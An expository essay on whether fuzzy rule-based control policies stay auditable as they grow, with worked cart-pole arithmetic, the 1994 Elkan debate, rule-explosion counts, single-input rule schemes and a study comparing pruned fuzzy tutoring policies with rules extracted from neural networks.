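# Whether fuzzy rule-based policies stay auditable as learned controllers grow in complexity

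## How a fuzzy controller works and what it means to audit one

A fuzzy controller is a program that runs a machine using if-then rules whose conditions can be partly true. One rule for an anti-lock brake might read "if the brakes are warm and the speed is not very high, ease the pressure slightly". Many times a second, the program calculates how far each rule applies to the current sensor readings and blends the rules' outputs into one command. Cement kilns, subway trains, cameras and washing machines have all used fuzzy controllers. Machine-learning researchers call such a controller a fuzzy rule-based policy, where a policy is the function that maps what a controller observes to what it does. They often offer these policies as a readable substitute for neural networks, and sometimes obtain them by distillation, which means training a simpler model to imitate a working neural policy.

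Ideally, a person could read a fuzzy controller's rules and know what the machine will do. This is partly possible for a small controller, and working through one by hand shows how far.

### Where the method came from

Lotfi Zadeh, an engineer at Berkeley, introduced fuzzy sets in 1965. A thing can belong to a fuzzy set to any degree between 0 and 1, rather than being simply in or out as with an ordinary set. In 1973 Zadeh added variables whose values are words, such as "small" or "fast", each defined by a fuzzy set. Mamdani and Assilian, working in London, reported in 1975 that they had controlled a small steam engine with rules phrased roughly as an operator would phrase them. Engineers applied fuzzy rules to a Danish cement kiln in 1976. Takagi and Sugeno published a variant in 1985 that uses formulas instead of words in the "then" part of each rule, which made it easier to fit to recorded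 data. Two years later the Japanese city of Sendai opened a subway line on which fuzzy rules handled acceleration and braking.

Readability was part of fuzzy control's appeal from the start, because the rules came from people. *The Paradoxical Success of Fuzzy Logic* (Elkan, Berenji and colleagues, 1994), a magazine debate between critics and defenders of the field, recounts that engineers got their rules by interviewing experts, and that the method suited the vague words experts use. *Some Crisp Thoughts on Fuzzy Logic* (Abramovitch, 1994), written from a control engineer's perspective, argues that the best-known successes (trains, model helicopters, trucks backing up to a dock) all replaced a human operator who already had a working set of rules. On this account, fuzzy logic "does not generate a control law" but transcribes one that the operator already has. If that is right, early rule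 bases were readable largely because they began as statements made by people, whereas rules produced by a learning algorithm do not.

### Four rules for a cart-pole

The cart-pole is the standard toy problem of control: a pole stands on a hinge on top of a cart, and the controller pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole up. A full description of the system needs four numbers, but the controller here uses only two of them. One is the pole's angle θ in degrees, positive when the pole leans right. The other is its angular velocity ω in degrees per second, positive when it swings right. (Since this controller ignores the cart's position, the cart may well drift off the end of its track.)

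Each input has two fuzzy sets. For the pole's angle θ, the degree of "leaning right" rises in a straight line from 0 at −10° to 1 at +10°, given by (θ + 10)/20. That line is the set's membership function, which gives the degree to which each input value belongs to the set, and "leaning right" is the set's linguistic label. The degree of "leaning left" is one minus the degree of "leaning right". For the angular velocity ω, the degree of "swinging right" rises from 0 at −50° per second to 1 at +50° per second, given by (ω + 50)/100, and the degree of "swinging left" is one minus that. Outside these ranges, the degrees stay at 0 or 1.

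Two inputs with two sets each give four combinations, so there are four rules. The "if" part of a rule is its antecedent and the "then" part is its consequent. Here the consequent is a force in newtons, negative for a push to the left.

Suppose the sensors read θ = 4 and ω = −20, so the pole leans slightly right and is swinging back to the left. The pole is leaning right to degree 14/20 = 0.7 and leaning left to degree 0.3. It is swinging right to degree 30/100 = 0.3 and swinging left to degree 0.7. A rule's firing strength is the degree to which its whole antecedent holds. When "and" joins the conditions in the antecedent, a common way to compute the firing strength is to multiply their degrees.

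| Rule | Antecedent | Consequent y_i | Firing strength f_i | f_i × y_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | leaning left and swinging left | −10 N | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 | −2.10 |
| 2 | leaning left and swinging right | −2 N | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 | −0.18 |
| 3 | leaning right and swinging left | +2 N | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 | +0.98 |
| 4 | leaning right and swinging right | +10 N | 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 | +2.10 |

The command is the average of the consequents, weighted by firing strength:

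y = Σ f_i y_i / Σ f_i = 0.80 / 1.00 = 0.8 N

So the controller pushes the cart gently to the right. The number 0.8 appears in no rule and comes from interpolation. Dubois, Prade and Smets, three of the contributors to the 1994 debate, stress that the weights in such an average measure how closely the reading resembles each rule's typical case. The weights are not probabilities, so a firing strength of 0.49 does not mean a 49 per cent chance that the pole is leaning right and swinging left. The sensors have already measured exactly what the pole is doing.

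The wording of the rules leaves some things open, including how to calculate "and". Zadeh's original "and" takes the smaller of two degrees instead of their product. With that choice, the four strengths become 0.3, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.3. The weighted sum is again 0.8, but the total weight is 1.6, so the force falls to 0.5 N, a drop of more than a third with the same rules and sensor readings. Calculating the force therefore requires the membership functions and the choice of operator as well as the rules.

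There is a shorter way to write this controller. Let a stand for the degree of "leaning right" and b for the degree of "swinging right". With multiplication for "and", the firing strengths always add up to 1, and the average becomes

y = −10(1−a)(1−b) − 2(1−a)b + 2a(1−b) + 10ab = −10 + 12a + 8b

Substituting the formulas for a and b gives y = 0.6θ + 0.08ω. This is a proportional-derivative controller, a standard design much older than fuzzy logic, and for the reading above it gives 2.4 − 1.6 = 0.8 N, as it should. The formula is linear only because the numbers chosen make the ab terms cancel. If rule 3 had +5 N as its consequent, they would not cancel, and the rules would describe a curved surface. The example still supports Abramovitch's point about transcription, because the rules and the equation express the same control law and the rules are not obviously clearer.

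### Mamdani and TSK systems

The controller above is a Takagi-Sugeno-Kang (TSK) controller whose consequents are constants. A TSK consequent can also be a linear formula, as in "if the pole is leaning right and swinging left, then the force is 0.5θ + 0.1ω + 1". Each rule is then a linear controller for one region of states, and the weighted average blends smoothly between rules.

In a Mamdani system the consequents are also fuzzy sets, such as "push hard left" or "push lightly left". The program cuts off the top of each output set at its rule's firing strength, overlays the clipped sets, and takes the centre of gravity of the area under their outer contour as its command. If the four output sets are triangles 8 N wide at the base, each centred on one of the four numbers in the table, then with the smaller-of-two "and" the same sensor reading gives about 0.36 N, a third answer from the same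 rules.

A Mamdani rule is easier to read than a TSK rule because both sides are in words an operator might use. Its output is harder to compute, since that requires finding the centre of gravity of an irregular polygon, which few people can do in their heads. TSK systems are easier to train. Once the firing strengths are fixed, the output depends linearly on the consequents, so ordinary least squares or gradient descent can set them. In the worked state, for example, raising rule 3's consequent by 1 N raises the force by exactly 0.49 N. Linear formulas make the rules harder to read, since four rules with three coefficients each have twelve numbers and no words on the "then" side. Rules whose consequent is a single number fall between the two in readability, because a reader can translate "+2 N" into "push lightly right" without much loss.

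### What an auditor has to do

Simulatability is how easily a person can work out by hand what a model will do. It is a more useful standard than readability, which is too loose to test because a person can understand every rule and still be wrong about what the controller will do. A model is simulatable for one input if a person can trace a given sensor reading through to the action in reasonable time. It is simulatable as a whole if a person can hold the entire model in mind and reason about everything it does. A controller with 500 rules, of which only four fire in any given state, might be easy to simulate for one input but practically impossible to simulate as a whole.

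In an audit, a person examines a policy to get a specific kind of answer, and four kinds are worth distinguishing.

To predict the action in one state, the auditor does the calculation in the table, looking up the degrees, multiplying, and averaging to get a force. With four rules, this takes a minute or two by hand. It requires only simulatability for one input, which is probably what most people mean when they call a fuzzy policy transparent.

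Describing behaviour over a region means saying, for example, what the controller does when the pole leans right but is already coming back. Rule 3 alone suggests a light push to the right. The equation shows that this push weakens as the pole returns faster, passes through zero, and becomes a push to the left. An auditor who relied on the rule would therefore be right only about slow returns.

Auditing also includes finding faults, whether accidental or planted as a test. Some faults are visible in the wording of the rules. If a typing error gave rule 4 a consequent of −10 N, the rule would read "leaning right and swinging right, push hard left", and anyone who knew that the push should go toward the lean would notice. But if the two angle curves were shifted 3° to the right, the controller would apply zero force to a motionless pole at 3° of lean and push an upright pole the wrong way,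 while the wording of all four rules stayed the same.

Last, an auditor may have to confirm that a forbidden action never occurs. This is the most demanding of the four tasks, because one exception anywhere defeats the claim. Some limits are easy to confirm. A weighted average always lies within the range of the values it averages, so the consequents alone prove that the toy controller never pushes harder than 10 N. But the controller violates the limit "never push left while the pole leans right", which a careful reader would believe it obeys because both rules about a right-leaning pole have rightward consequents. At 5° of lean to the right, with the pole swinging back at 40° per second, the force is 3.0 − 3.2 = −0.2 N, a push to the left. This push is sensible braking, and it occurs because a pole at 5° to the right still counts as "leaning left" to degree 0.25, so rule 1 contributes to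 the force.

A third set for the angle, "upright", would bring the labels closer to ordinary speech. It would also raise the number of rules from four to six, or to nine if velocity also had a middle set.

### Elkan's argument about size

Researchers already disagreed thirty years ago about whether any of this would hold as controllers grew. In *The Paradoxical Success of Fuzzy Logic*, Elkan (1993) asked why fuzzy logic had done so well in control when hardly any deployed expert systems used it for reasoning. He predicted that larger fuzzy controllers would meet the same problems of scale as other rule-based systems. *IEEE Expert* published a revised version under the same title the next year, with fifteen replies (Elkan et al., 1994).

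Elkan's argument starts from five features that almost all deployed fuzzy controllers shared. They had fewer than 100 rules, often fewer than 20. The rules formed a flat list, so no rule's conclusion fed another rule's condition. The rules linked sensor readings directly to actuator settings, with no causal model of the machine in between. People or algorithms had tuned the controllers' numerical parameters over many trials. Finally, the controllers used fuzzy operators. Elkan held that the first four features explained the controllers' success and that the fuzzy operators were incidental, so other rule formalisms with tunable parameters should have worked as well.

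In Elkan's account, the four features solved the credit assignment problem, which is deciding which part of a system to change when the only evidence is how the whole performed. A small rule base leaves few places to look, and short paths from input to output keep the effect of a change local. Repeated trials supply evidence, and continuous parameters let a little evidence justify a small adjustment. Elkan was writing about designers, but a designer who asks which rule caused a bad outcome is doing much the same job as an auditor who looks for a fault. If Elkan was right, then auditability too came from the small rule base and short paths, and there is no reason to expect a controller without them to stay auditable just because it is fuzzy.

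Much of the debate in the replies concerned Elkan's theorem that one version of fuzzy logic reduces to ordinary true-or-false logic. Zadeh, Ruspini, Yager and others objected that the proof tacitly assumes the law of excluded middle, which fuzzy logic deliberately gives up. Thirteen years later, *On Elkan's theorems* (Bělohlávek and Klir, 2007) clarified the result with simpler proofs. The theorem has little bearing on controllers, as Elkan granted, because they do not chain inferences. Zadeh's reply distinguished fuzzy logic in the narrow sense, a formal system of reasoning, from the broad sense in which engineers use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic* makes the same distinction and places fuzzy control in the broad sense.

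The replies about size matter more here. Berenji, then at NASA's Ames Research Center, argued that Elkan had reversed cause and effect. Fuzzy controllers need few rules because each fuzzy condition covers a wide range of values and interpolation fills the gaps between them. Yager and Zadeh made similar points, and Zadeh described the reduction in rules as a form of data compression. The toy controller supports these arguments in a small way. Its four rules give a definite force for every combination of angle and velocity, whereas a table of crisp cases would need a great many entries to be as smooth.

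Mamdani, whose steam engine work started the field, argued that changing a parameter of a conventional controller alters its response everywhere, while changing one fuzzy rule alters it only near that rule. An auditor could then check rules more or less one at a time. But this works only if the fuzzy sets are narrow enough. In the toy controller, each set covers the whole working range, so a change to rule 3 shifts the force in nearly every state. To keep the effects of a change local, the designer must use more and narrower sets, which requires more rules and sacrifices some of the compactness that Berenji praised.

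Berenji responded to the claim that fuzzy controllers are shallow by naming some that were already layered, including one for a helicopter and one for a three-link pendulum, and added that engineers often flatten a two-step inference into a single rule with a longer condition. Elkan replied that the ideas for organising the larger systems came from mainstream AI and were not specific to fuzzy logic. Serchuk later rejected the underlying distinction between controllers and expert systems in *Elkan’s ‘Paradox’ and the Correctness of Fuzzy Logic*, but said the fuzzy community still had to make a positive case for its methods.

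Chandrasekaran, who mostly sympathizes with Elkan, raises perhaps the most troubling problem for anyone who wants to audit a system by reading its rules. Mycin, a celebrated medical expert system of the 1970s, consisted of explicit rules, and people credited them for its success. Chandrasekaran instead credits a classification strategy that the programmers had expressed through the rules. Although every rule was legible, the strategy, which an overseer would most want to know, was not written in any of them, and analysts had to reconstruct it.

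Abramovitch took a middle position in a talk that same spring, pointing out that many fuzzy success stories also involved extra sensors, fast sampling and cheap microprocessors, on appliances that had never had a feedback loop. Abramovitch had yet to see a comparison that held sensors, actuators, sampling rate and computing power equal. Smooth interpolation between control regimes was the only inherently fuzzy item on the list of reasons why fuzzy control worked.

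In his closing answer, Elkan accepted that interpolation is a real advantage, but he found it hard to see how blending the conclusions of a few neighbouring rules could cut the knowledge a complex controller needs by more than about a factor of ten. Klir and Yuan had pointed out that fuzzy controllers can approximate any continuous function, but polynomials and neural networks can too, so the important question is how large the approximation has to be. Elkan noted that the number of rules in a fuzzy controller grows exponentially with the number of inputs, as the fuzzy-logic advocates Kosko and Isaka had acknowledged. With five fuzzy sets per input, each new input multiplies the size of a complete rule base by five, so two new inputs more than cancel a tenfold saving.

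## Why the number of rules grows with the number of inputs

In a complete rule base, every combination of fuzzy sets has its own rule, so an auditor can look up the rule for any state. If each of n inputs has k fuzzy sets, there are k choices for each of the n conditions, and so k^n rules. Researchers call this growth rule explosion. When the inputs have different numbers of sets, the number of rules is the product of those numbers. *Complete Rule Bases*, a documentation page from the control-software maker NI, describes a vehicle-steering controller with five sets for position and seven for orientation, which gives 35 rules.

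| Inputs | Example | Rules with three sets per input | Rules with five sets per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Cart-pole with all four readings | 81 | 625 |
| 8 | Lunar lander, a simulated spacecraft | 6,561 | 390,625 |
| 17 | Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot | 129,140,163 | about 7.6 × 10^11 |

At ten seconds a rule, an auditor could read the 625 cart-pole rules in under two hours. The lander's 390,625 rules would take about 27 working weeks, and the larger Walker2d rule base would take about 240,000 years of nonstop reading. Using fewer fuzzy sets per input reduces the number of rules, but each input needs at least two sets to affect the output, and 17 inputs with two sets each still give 131,072 rules.

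Long before that, the auditor can no longer see the whole rule base in one table. NI recommends writing the rules as a matrix because this helps to reveal inconsistencies. In a 5 × 7 matrix, a consequent that breaks the pattern around it is easy to spot. Four inputs with five sets each need 25 matrices of 25 cells, and each matrix shows only half of a typical cell's neighbours.

In *Additive Fuzzy Systems*, Kosko (2018) treats each rule as a patch in the combined space of inputs and outputs. Together, the patches must cover the graph of the control function. For n inputs and p outputs, Kosko puts the number of rules on the order of k^(n+p−1), which is k^n when there is one output. Walker2d has 17 inputs and six motors, so five fuzzy sets per variable (k = 5) would give 5^22, or about 2.4 × 10^15 rules. That estimate seems too high for a controller, since 5^17 antecedents are enough if each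 rule carries six consequents, one per motor. Kosko also warns that tuning a fuzzy system with only four independent variables is often intractable in practice.

Counting rules can also mislead in the other direction. Kosko discusses a theorem by Watkins according to which two fuzzy rules can reproduce any bounded, non-constant function exactly. The construction is short. Suppose a policy f has lowest output m and highest output M, and define a fuzzy set A to which each state x belongs to degree a(x) = (f(x) − m)/(M − m). The rules "if the state is A, output M" and "if the state is not A, output m" then give

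a(x)·M + (1 − a(x))·m = f(x)

Anyone could present a large neural network as two fuzzy rules this way, by putting the whole network inside the membership function of A. A short rule list is informative only if its fuzzy sets are simple curves, preferably over one input each. Several methods avoid rule explosion while keeping the sets simple, but each makes the policy harder to audit in some way.

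### Single-input rules

Combs and Andrews (1998), in *Combinatorial rule explosion eliminated by a fuzzy rule configuration*, proposed replacing joint conditions with rules that each have one condition, such as "if the pole is leaning right, push right". The controller combines the conclusions of all the rules. For n inputs with k fuzzy sets each, this takes k × n rules instead of k^n. With five sets per input, the cart-pole needs 20 rules, the lander 40 and Walker2d 85.

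The justification was an identity of classical logic:

[(p and q) → r] ⇔ [(p → r) or (q → r)]

In classical logic, "p → r" is false only when p is true and r is false. Both "(p and q) → r" and "(p → r) or (q → r)" are therefore false only when p and q are true and r is false, so the two are equivalent. Applied to a machine, this identity turns "if the valve is open and the pump is running, water flows" into "either an open valve is enough for water to flow, or a running pump is". The second statement is true at every moment only because a conditional with a false "if" part counts as true, and no engineer would write either half as a rule. Also, every rule in a rule base is meant to hold, but the identity guarantees only that at least one of the two conditionals does.

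Critics responded within a year or so. In *Comments on "Combinatorial rule explosion eliminated by a fuzzy rule configuration"* (Mendel, Liang and Combs, 1999), Mendel and Liang called the equivalence very significant but raised four points about it. They concluded that one has to "look past the mathematics" and ask whether the replacement makes sense (quoted in Baczyński and Jayaram, 2009, *On the Distributivity of Fuzzy Implications Over Nilpotent or Strict Triangular Conorms*). In a printed reply, Combs conceded some of the points and said that he and Andrews would present the results differently if they were starting again. In *Comment on "Combinatorial rule explosion eliminated by a fuzzy rule configuration"* (Dick, Kandel and Combs, 1999), Dick and Kandel called the approach "mathematically invalid" and gave an example. Combs answered that they were confusing the question of whether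 the two forms are equivalent in fuzzy logic with the question of whether single-input rules can overcome the growth in rules.

Mathematicians have since answered the question about equivalence. Trillas and Alsina showed in 2002 that, for the main families of fuzzy implication, the identity holds only with particular operators. Balasubramaniam and Rao (2004), in *On the Distributivity of Implication Operators Over T and S Norms*, state the result as a theorem for two of those families: the identity holds if and only if "and" takes the smaller of two degrees and "or" takes the larger. Suppose p and q are fully true and r holds to degree 0.6. The left side is then 0.6 and the right side is "0.6 or 0.6", so the two are equal only if "0.6 or 0.6" is 0.6. Among the standard versions of "or", only the one that takes the larger degree always returns the same degree when both inputs are equal. A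 similar argument, with p and q set to the same partial degree, shows that "and" must take the smaller. The cart-pole controller worked through earlier multiplies degrees, so the identity can't be used to rewrite it.

As it happens, that controller can be rewritten anyway, which supports Combs's view that there were two questions. *Layered URC fuzzy systems* (Weinschenk, Marks and Combs, 2003) gives the conditions under which single-input rules match a joint rule table exactly. The degrees on each input must add up to 1, and the table must be additively separable, meaning that each entry is a sum of one number per input. The cart-pole table has the entries −10, −2, +2 and +10. These are sums of −6 or +6 for the angle and −4 or +4 for the angular velocity. Since the controller averages over two inputs, each number has to double, which gives four single-input rules:

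- if the pole is leaning left, −12 N
- if the pole is leaning right, +12 N
- if the pole is swinging left, −8 N
- if the pole is swinging right, +8 N

In the earlier example, where the pole leaned right to degree 0.7 and swung right to degree 0.3, the sum is −3.6 + 8.4 − 5.6 + 2.4 = 1.6. Dividing by the total weight of 2 gives 0.8 N, as before.

With two inputs and two sets each, the number of rules doesn't fall, but the meaning of a rule changes. The controller never pushes with 12 N, because each consequent is now only one contribution to an average. The auditor can no longer read the largest possible force off the list, and has to add the largest consequent for each input and divide by two to get the 10 N limit.

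Where such a rule base is adequate, it is very easy to audit, because each input contributes one curve that an auditor can plot and check separately. Walker2d would need 17 curves per motor. Statisticians call this form a generalized additive model. It cannot express interactions, where the effect of one input depends on another.

Consider a platform on two legs, each with a load sensor. If both loads are low or both are high, the levelling jack should stay off (output 0). If one is low and the other high, the jack should run (output 1). Let u_L and u_H be the contributions of a low and a high reading on the left leg, and v_L and v_H those on the right. Single-input rules would have to satisfy

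u_L + v_L = 0 and u_H + v_H = 0

u_L + v_H = 1 and u_H + v_L = 1

Adding the equations on the first line gives u_L + u_H + v_L + v_H = 0. Adding those on the second line gives the same sum equal to 2, so no choice of numbers satisfies all four equations. If all four cases are equally common, the least-squares fit is 0.5 everywhere, which means the controller's output doesn't depend on either sensor.

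Weinschenk, Marks and Combs discuss the same problem as the fuzzy XOR, or "exclusive or", and point out that it also defeats a neural network without a hidden layer. Their table has three sets per input:

| | Left low | Left medium | Left high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right low | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Right medium | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Right high | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

A designer can repair a single-input rule base by adding corrective terms, which are ordinary joint rules for the cells it gets wrong. In this example, the single-input rules give 0.5 everywhere, which is wrong in all four corners. Adding four corrections to the six single-input rules makes ten rules, one more than the nine in the full table.

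Weinschenk, Combs and Marks (2003) defended the method in *Avoidance of rule explosion by mapping fuzzy systems to a union rule configuration*. They proved that any joint rule base has a single-input counterpart with identical performance, but claimed to avoid rule explosion only "for many problems". The proof covers every rule base because it allows corrective terms, which can bring the explosion back. It is hard to say how often this happens in practice. They report that, in their experience, many rule tables in industry are separable, but they give no count. For the rest, they propose a second layer of rules that works on mixtures of the inputs. In *On the use of Fourier methods in URC fuzzy system design*, Weinschenk, Marks and Combs (2004) give an algorithm for computing that layer's weights.

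A small change would make even the cart-pole controller need a correction. If rule 3 has the +5 N consequent mentioned earlier, the controller's formula becomes y = −10 + 15a + 8b − 3ab, and single-input rules cannot produce the −3ab term. Many of the limits an auditor cares about also depend on a combination of inputs, such as "accelerate only if the road is dry and the car is driving straight".

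### Rules only where there are data

A machine visits very few of the states in a complete grid. *Heuristic Design of Fuzzy Inference Systems* (Ojha, Abraham and Snášel, 2019), a review of three decades of research, contrasts the grid with clustering methods. These methods group the recorded states and place rules only where the groups are, so the number of rules depends on the data instead of growing automatically with each new input.

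*Human-Readable Neuro-Fuzzy Networks from Frequent Yet Discernible Patterns in Reward-Based Environments* (Hostetter, Saha and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example with eight artificially sampled cart-pole states. An algorithm goes through the readings one at a time and creates a new bell-shaped fuzzy set whenever no existing set covers a reading well enough. This produces three sets for the cart's position, three for its velocity, two for the pole's angle and three for its angular velocity, so a rule for every combination of sets would mean 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 54 rules. A clustering step then merges two similar states. Finally, the Wang–Mendel method, a standard procedure from 1992, produces seven rules by choosing the best-fitting set on every input for each remaining state and discarding any duplicates.

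The other 47 combinations have no rule, but the controller still acts in them, because a bell curve never reaches zero and so every rule fires at least slightly. For example, the cart may be far to the left (−3.96) and almost still (0.02), with the pole leaning left (−0.37 radians) and its angular velocity slightly negative (−0.28). Each reading lies at the exact centre of a fuzzy set, but none of the seven rules has this combination. With the published centres and widths, and multiplication for "and", the strongest rule fires to degree 0.027. After normalisation it receives 42 per cent of the weight, even though its antecedent describes a pole leaning right. Two other rules share nearly all of the rest.

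An auditor who reads the seven rules would notice none of this, because the list doesn't show which rules are missing. The usual safeguard is ε-completeness, which requires every input to belong to at least one fuzzy set, or match at least one rule, to a minimum degree ε. Without it, all the firing strengths may be close to zero, and the weighted average can fail because it divides by zero. The requirement is weak if it applies only to the sets. In the state just described, every reading belongs to a set to degree 1, but no rule fits.

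Hostetter and colleagues note that a larger clustering threshold gives fewer rules but risks a poorer approximation. The data also come from an earlier policy, and a new policy may steer the machine into states that the old one never visited. An auditor therefore needs to know which states the data cover as well as what the rules are.

Kosko describes another way to place rules, which is to "patch the bumps". If a designer can use only a few rules, the best places for them are the peaks and troughs of the function. Kosko reports that learning algorithms tend to move rules there first and then use any extra ones to fill in between. An auditor reading rules placed this way would learn a good deal about the most extreme commands but much less about the slopes, where the controller changes from one command to another.

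### Rules with few conditions

A rule can also leave inputs out. With five sets per input, a cart-pole rule that mentions only two of the four inputs covers 25 cells of the complete grid. With k sets for each of n inputs, a rule with m conditions covers k^(n−m) cells, so a three-condition rule for Walker2d would cover about six billion. Ojha and colleagues call rules that leave out inputs incomplete, although a short rule is usually easier to read than a complete one.

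The drawback is that short rules overlap. In a grid, the auditor finds the cell for a given state and reads off its rule. A list of short rules has no such cells, so the auditor has to go through the whole list to find every rule that applies. "If the pole is leaning right, push right" and "if the cart is near the right end of the track, push left" are both sensible, but they conflict whenever both conditions hold. Algorithms that search for antecedents, such as the genetic algorithm of Xiong (2002), can penalize conflicts in the score they optimize. This reduces the number of contradictions, but the auditor still has to search the whole list.

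Omissions are also easy to miss. Someone reading the four cart-pole rules would not notice that they leave out cart position unless they already knew that it mattered.

### A tutoring policy with 142 inputs

Hostetter and colleagues tested sparse placement and short rules together on a problem with far too many inputs for a grid. Their policies ran a web-based tutor that taught undergraduates ten principles of probability. For each problem, the policy decided whether the student should solve it, study a worked solution or work through it with the tutor. It based the decision on 142 features from the student's log, such as time per step and use of hints. Even with two fuzzy sets per feature, a complete grid would have 2^142 rules, or about 5.6 × 10^42.

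The team's earlier method, CEW, uses the clustering procedure described above. It keeps the number of rules down, but every rule has a condition on every input. The new method, FYD (for "frequent yet discernible"), first adjusts the fuzzy sets by training Mamdani rules to reconstruct the original readings from their fuzzy degrees, while keeping each rule's firing strength close to its previous value. FYD then scores each fuzzy set. The score is high if the set is often active in the data, and low if the set appears in many rules or lies close to many other sets in a graph that links sets sharing a rule. If a set scores below a cutoff, FYD removes it from every rule.

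In the eight-state cart-pole example, pruning keeps 5 of the 11 fuzzy sets and 2 of the 7 rules. It discards the set for a pole leaning right because that set occurs in too many rules to count as distinctive, so neither surviving rule has a condition that refers to a pole leaning right. The method also deletes any rule whose remaining conditions are a subset of another rule's, because the longer rule is taken to capture its activation. This seems backwards, since a rule with fewer conditions covers more states. The deleted rule "if the pole is leaning left" applied whatever the cart was doing, while the longer rule that replaces it also requires, among other things, that the cart be nearly still. Eight random states are only an illustration, but an auditor of a pruned rule base would want to see a list of the sets and rules that were removed.

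Pruning did not visibly harm performance. Hostetter and colleagues tested the policies on three classic control tasks (cart-pole, a car that must rock its way out of a valley, and a two-link arm), with ten random seeds each. They trained all the policies on data from a neural network that had learned the task online. On average, FYD performed roughly as well as the neural networks and CEW. It did better in some cases, including cart-pole, and was often more stable than CEW.

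For the classroom trial, they trained tutoring policies on the logs of 2,421 earlier students and randomly assigned 225 new students to four versions of the tutor. Each version used one of FYD, CEW, a neural network, or ECLAIRE, a published algorithm that extracts rules from a neural network. After some students dropped out and those with perfect pretest scores were excluded, 173 remained. The four groups did not differ significantly in how much they learned (p = 0.924), but the FYD group finished training 38 to 43 minutes sooner than the others.

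The policies differed enormously in size. The last column of this table multiplies the two averages that Hostetter and colleagues report.

| Method | Rules | Conditions per rule | Conditions in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| FYD | 286.8 | 9.7 | about 2,792 |
| CEW | 269.8 | 142 | about 38,312 |
| ECLAIRE | 2.1 | 330.8 | about 695 |

FYD is more transparent than CEW on any sensible measure, with about a fourteenth as many conditions for a similar number of rules. The comparison with ECLAIRE depends on whether one counts conditions per rule or in total. Hostetter and colleagues describe their method, FYD, as more transparent because it has a thirty-fourth as many conditions per rule, but ECLAIRE has a quarter as many in total. At five seconds per condition, an auditor would need just under an hour for the ECLAIRE policy, nearly four hours for FYD and 53 hours for CEW.

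"Rule" means different things in the two systems, which is part of the difficulty. An ECLAIRE rule is a long series of groups joined by "or", and each group is a set of comparisons joined by "and". The two groups that Hostetter and colleagues print have six and five comparisons. If those are typical, an average ECLAIRE rule contains about 60 groups, and the whole policy amounts to some 125 ordinary rules of five or six comparisons each. Counted that way, ECLAIRE has fewer and shorter rules than FYD.

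The printed examples favour FYD in other ways. Its sample rule has three conditions, against an average of nearly ten, and is written in words: the student has few hints, average performance on the current problem, and often answers De Morgan's law correctly. The ECLAIRE sample is the smallest rule available, with 26 comparisons, and identifies features only by number, as in "s113 > 0.5". Using feature names would close some of that gap. The exact thresholds can also help an auditor. One group in the ECLAIRE rule requires feature 6 to be above 0.956 and at most 0.962. A band this narrow suggests that the rule is fitting noise, which a label such as "high" would have hidden.

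To predict a decision by the ECLAIRE policy, an auditor answers yes-or-no questions and can stop checking a group at the first "no". For the FYD policy, the auditor has to calculate the degree to which each condition holds, a firing strength for each of about 287 rules, and a weighted average for every available action. The tutor also used a hierarchy of policies, with separate ones for the steps within each problem, so a full audit would cover several rule bases. Hostetter and colleagues did not test whether anyone could do a full audit, since the students in the trial used the tutor and never had to read its rules.

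## What happens when several rules act at once

Designers make fuzzy sets overlap so that the controller's output changes gradually. If the cart-pole controller had sharp sets instead, with the pole counted as leaning left below 0° and right above it, the force would jump from −2 N to +10 N as a pole swinging right passed the vertical. Sensor readings that flickered around 0° would make the motor jerk back and forth. With the overlapping sets, the force changes by only 0.6 N per degree of lean.

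Because of this smoothness, most commands are blends of several rules' outputs and appear in no single rule. A designer can limit how many rules each blend combines. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026) describes a controller for an underwater robot that follows pipelines. Each control channel has five triangular fuzzy sets for the error and five for the error's rate of change, which gives 25 rules with constant consequents. If each triangle overlaps only its immediate neighbours, as is usual, a reading belongs to at most two sets per input, so at most four of the 25 rules fire, few enough for an auditor to check by hand. But each additional input doubles the limit, so in a complete grid up to 256 rules can fire at once for the eight-input lunar lander and up to 131,072 for Walker2d. *On the Functional Equivalence of TSK Fuzzy Systems to Neural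 Networks* (2019) warns that a fuzzy system becomes harder to interpret when it has too many rules or when each input activates too many of them.

### The slope of a blended output

An auditor often wants to know which way the command moves when an input changes, for example whether the controller pushes harder as the pole leans further. For a TSK system, calculus gives an exact answer. Let w_i be the normalised firing strength of rule i, which is its firing strength divided by the total for all rules, so that the weights add up to 1. Let f_i be the rule's consequent, which may be a formula in the input x. (In the cart-pole table, f_i stood for the firing strength.) The output is

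y = Σ w_i f_i

and by the product rule its slope is

y' = Σ w_i f_i' + Σ w_i' f_i

where a prime means the rate of change with x. The first sum averages the slopes of the individual rules, and is what a reader of the rules would expect. The second sum arises because a change in x also moves weight from one rule to another. Since the weights always add up to 1, any weight that one rule loses goes to the others, so this sum depends only on how much the rules' outputs differ. For two rules it equals w_2'(f_2 − f_1). It is large when control passes quickly between rules that disagree.

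The second sum can reverse the direction that every rule suggests. Take an input x between 0 and 1 and two rules:

- if x is low, output 4 + x (weight w_1 = 1 − x)
- if x is high, output x (weight w_2 = x)

In both rules the output rises with x. The blended output is

y = (1 − x)(4 + x) + x·x = 4 − 3x

which falls. The first sum contributes (1 − x) + x = 1 and the second contributes −(4 + x) + x = −4, so the slope is −3.

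| x | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

An auditor checking that the command rises with x would approve both rules and be wrong about the controller over the whole range. With several inputs, the same formula applies to each one separately. In the cart-pole controller, the consequents are constants, so the first sum is zero and all of the 0.6 N per degree comes from the second.

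### When a rule describes the behaviour around it

Engineers studied this problem closely in the 1990s, mostly in fuzzy models that predict how a machine will move, but the algebra is the same for a controller. Shorten, Murray-Smith and colleagues (1998), in *On the interpretation of local models in blended multiple model structures*, showed that a rule's formula gives the slope of the whole system only where the rule's weight is close to 1 and hardly changing. At x = 0 in the example above, rule 1 has all the weight and the output is exactly the 4 it specifies, but because that weight is already falling, the controller's slope is −3 while the rule's is +1.

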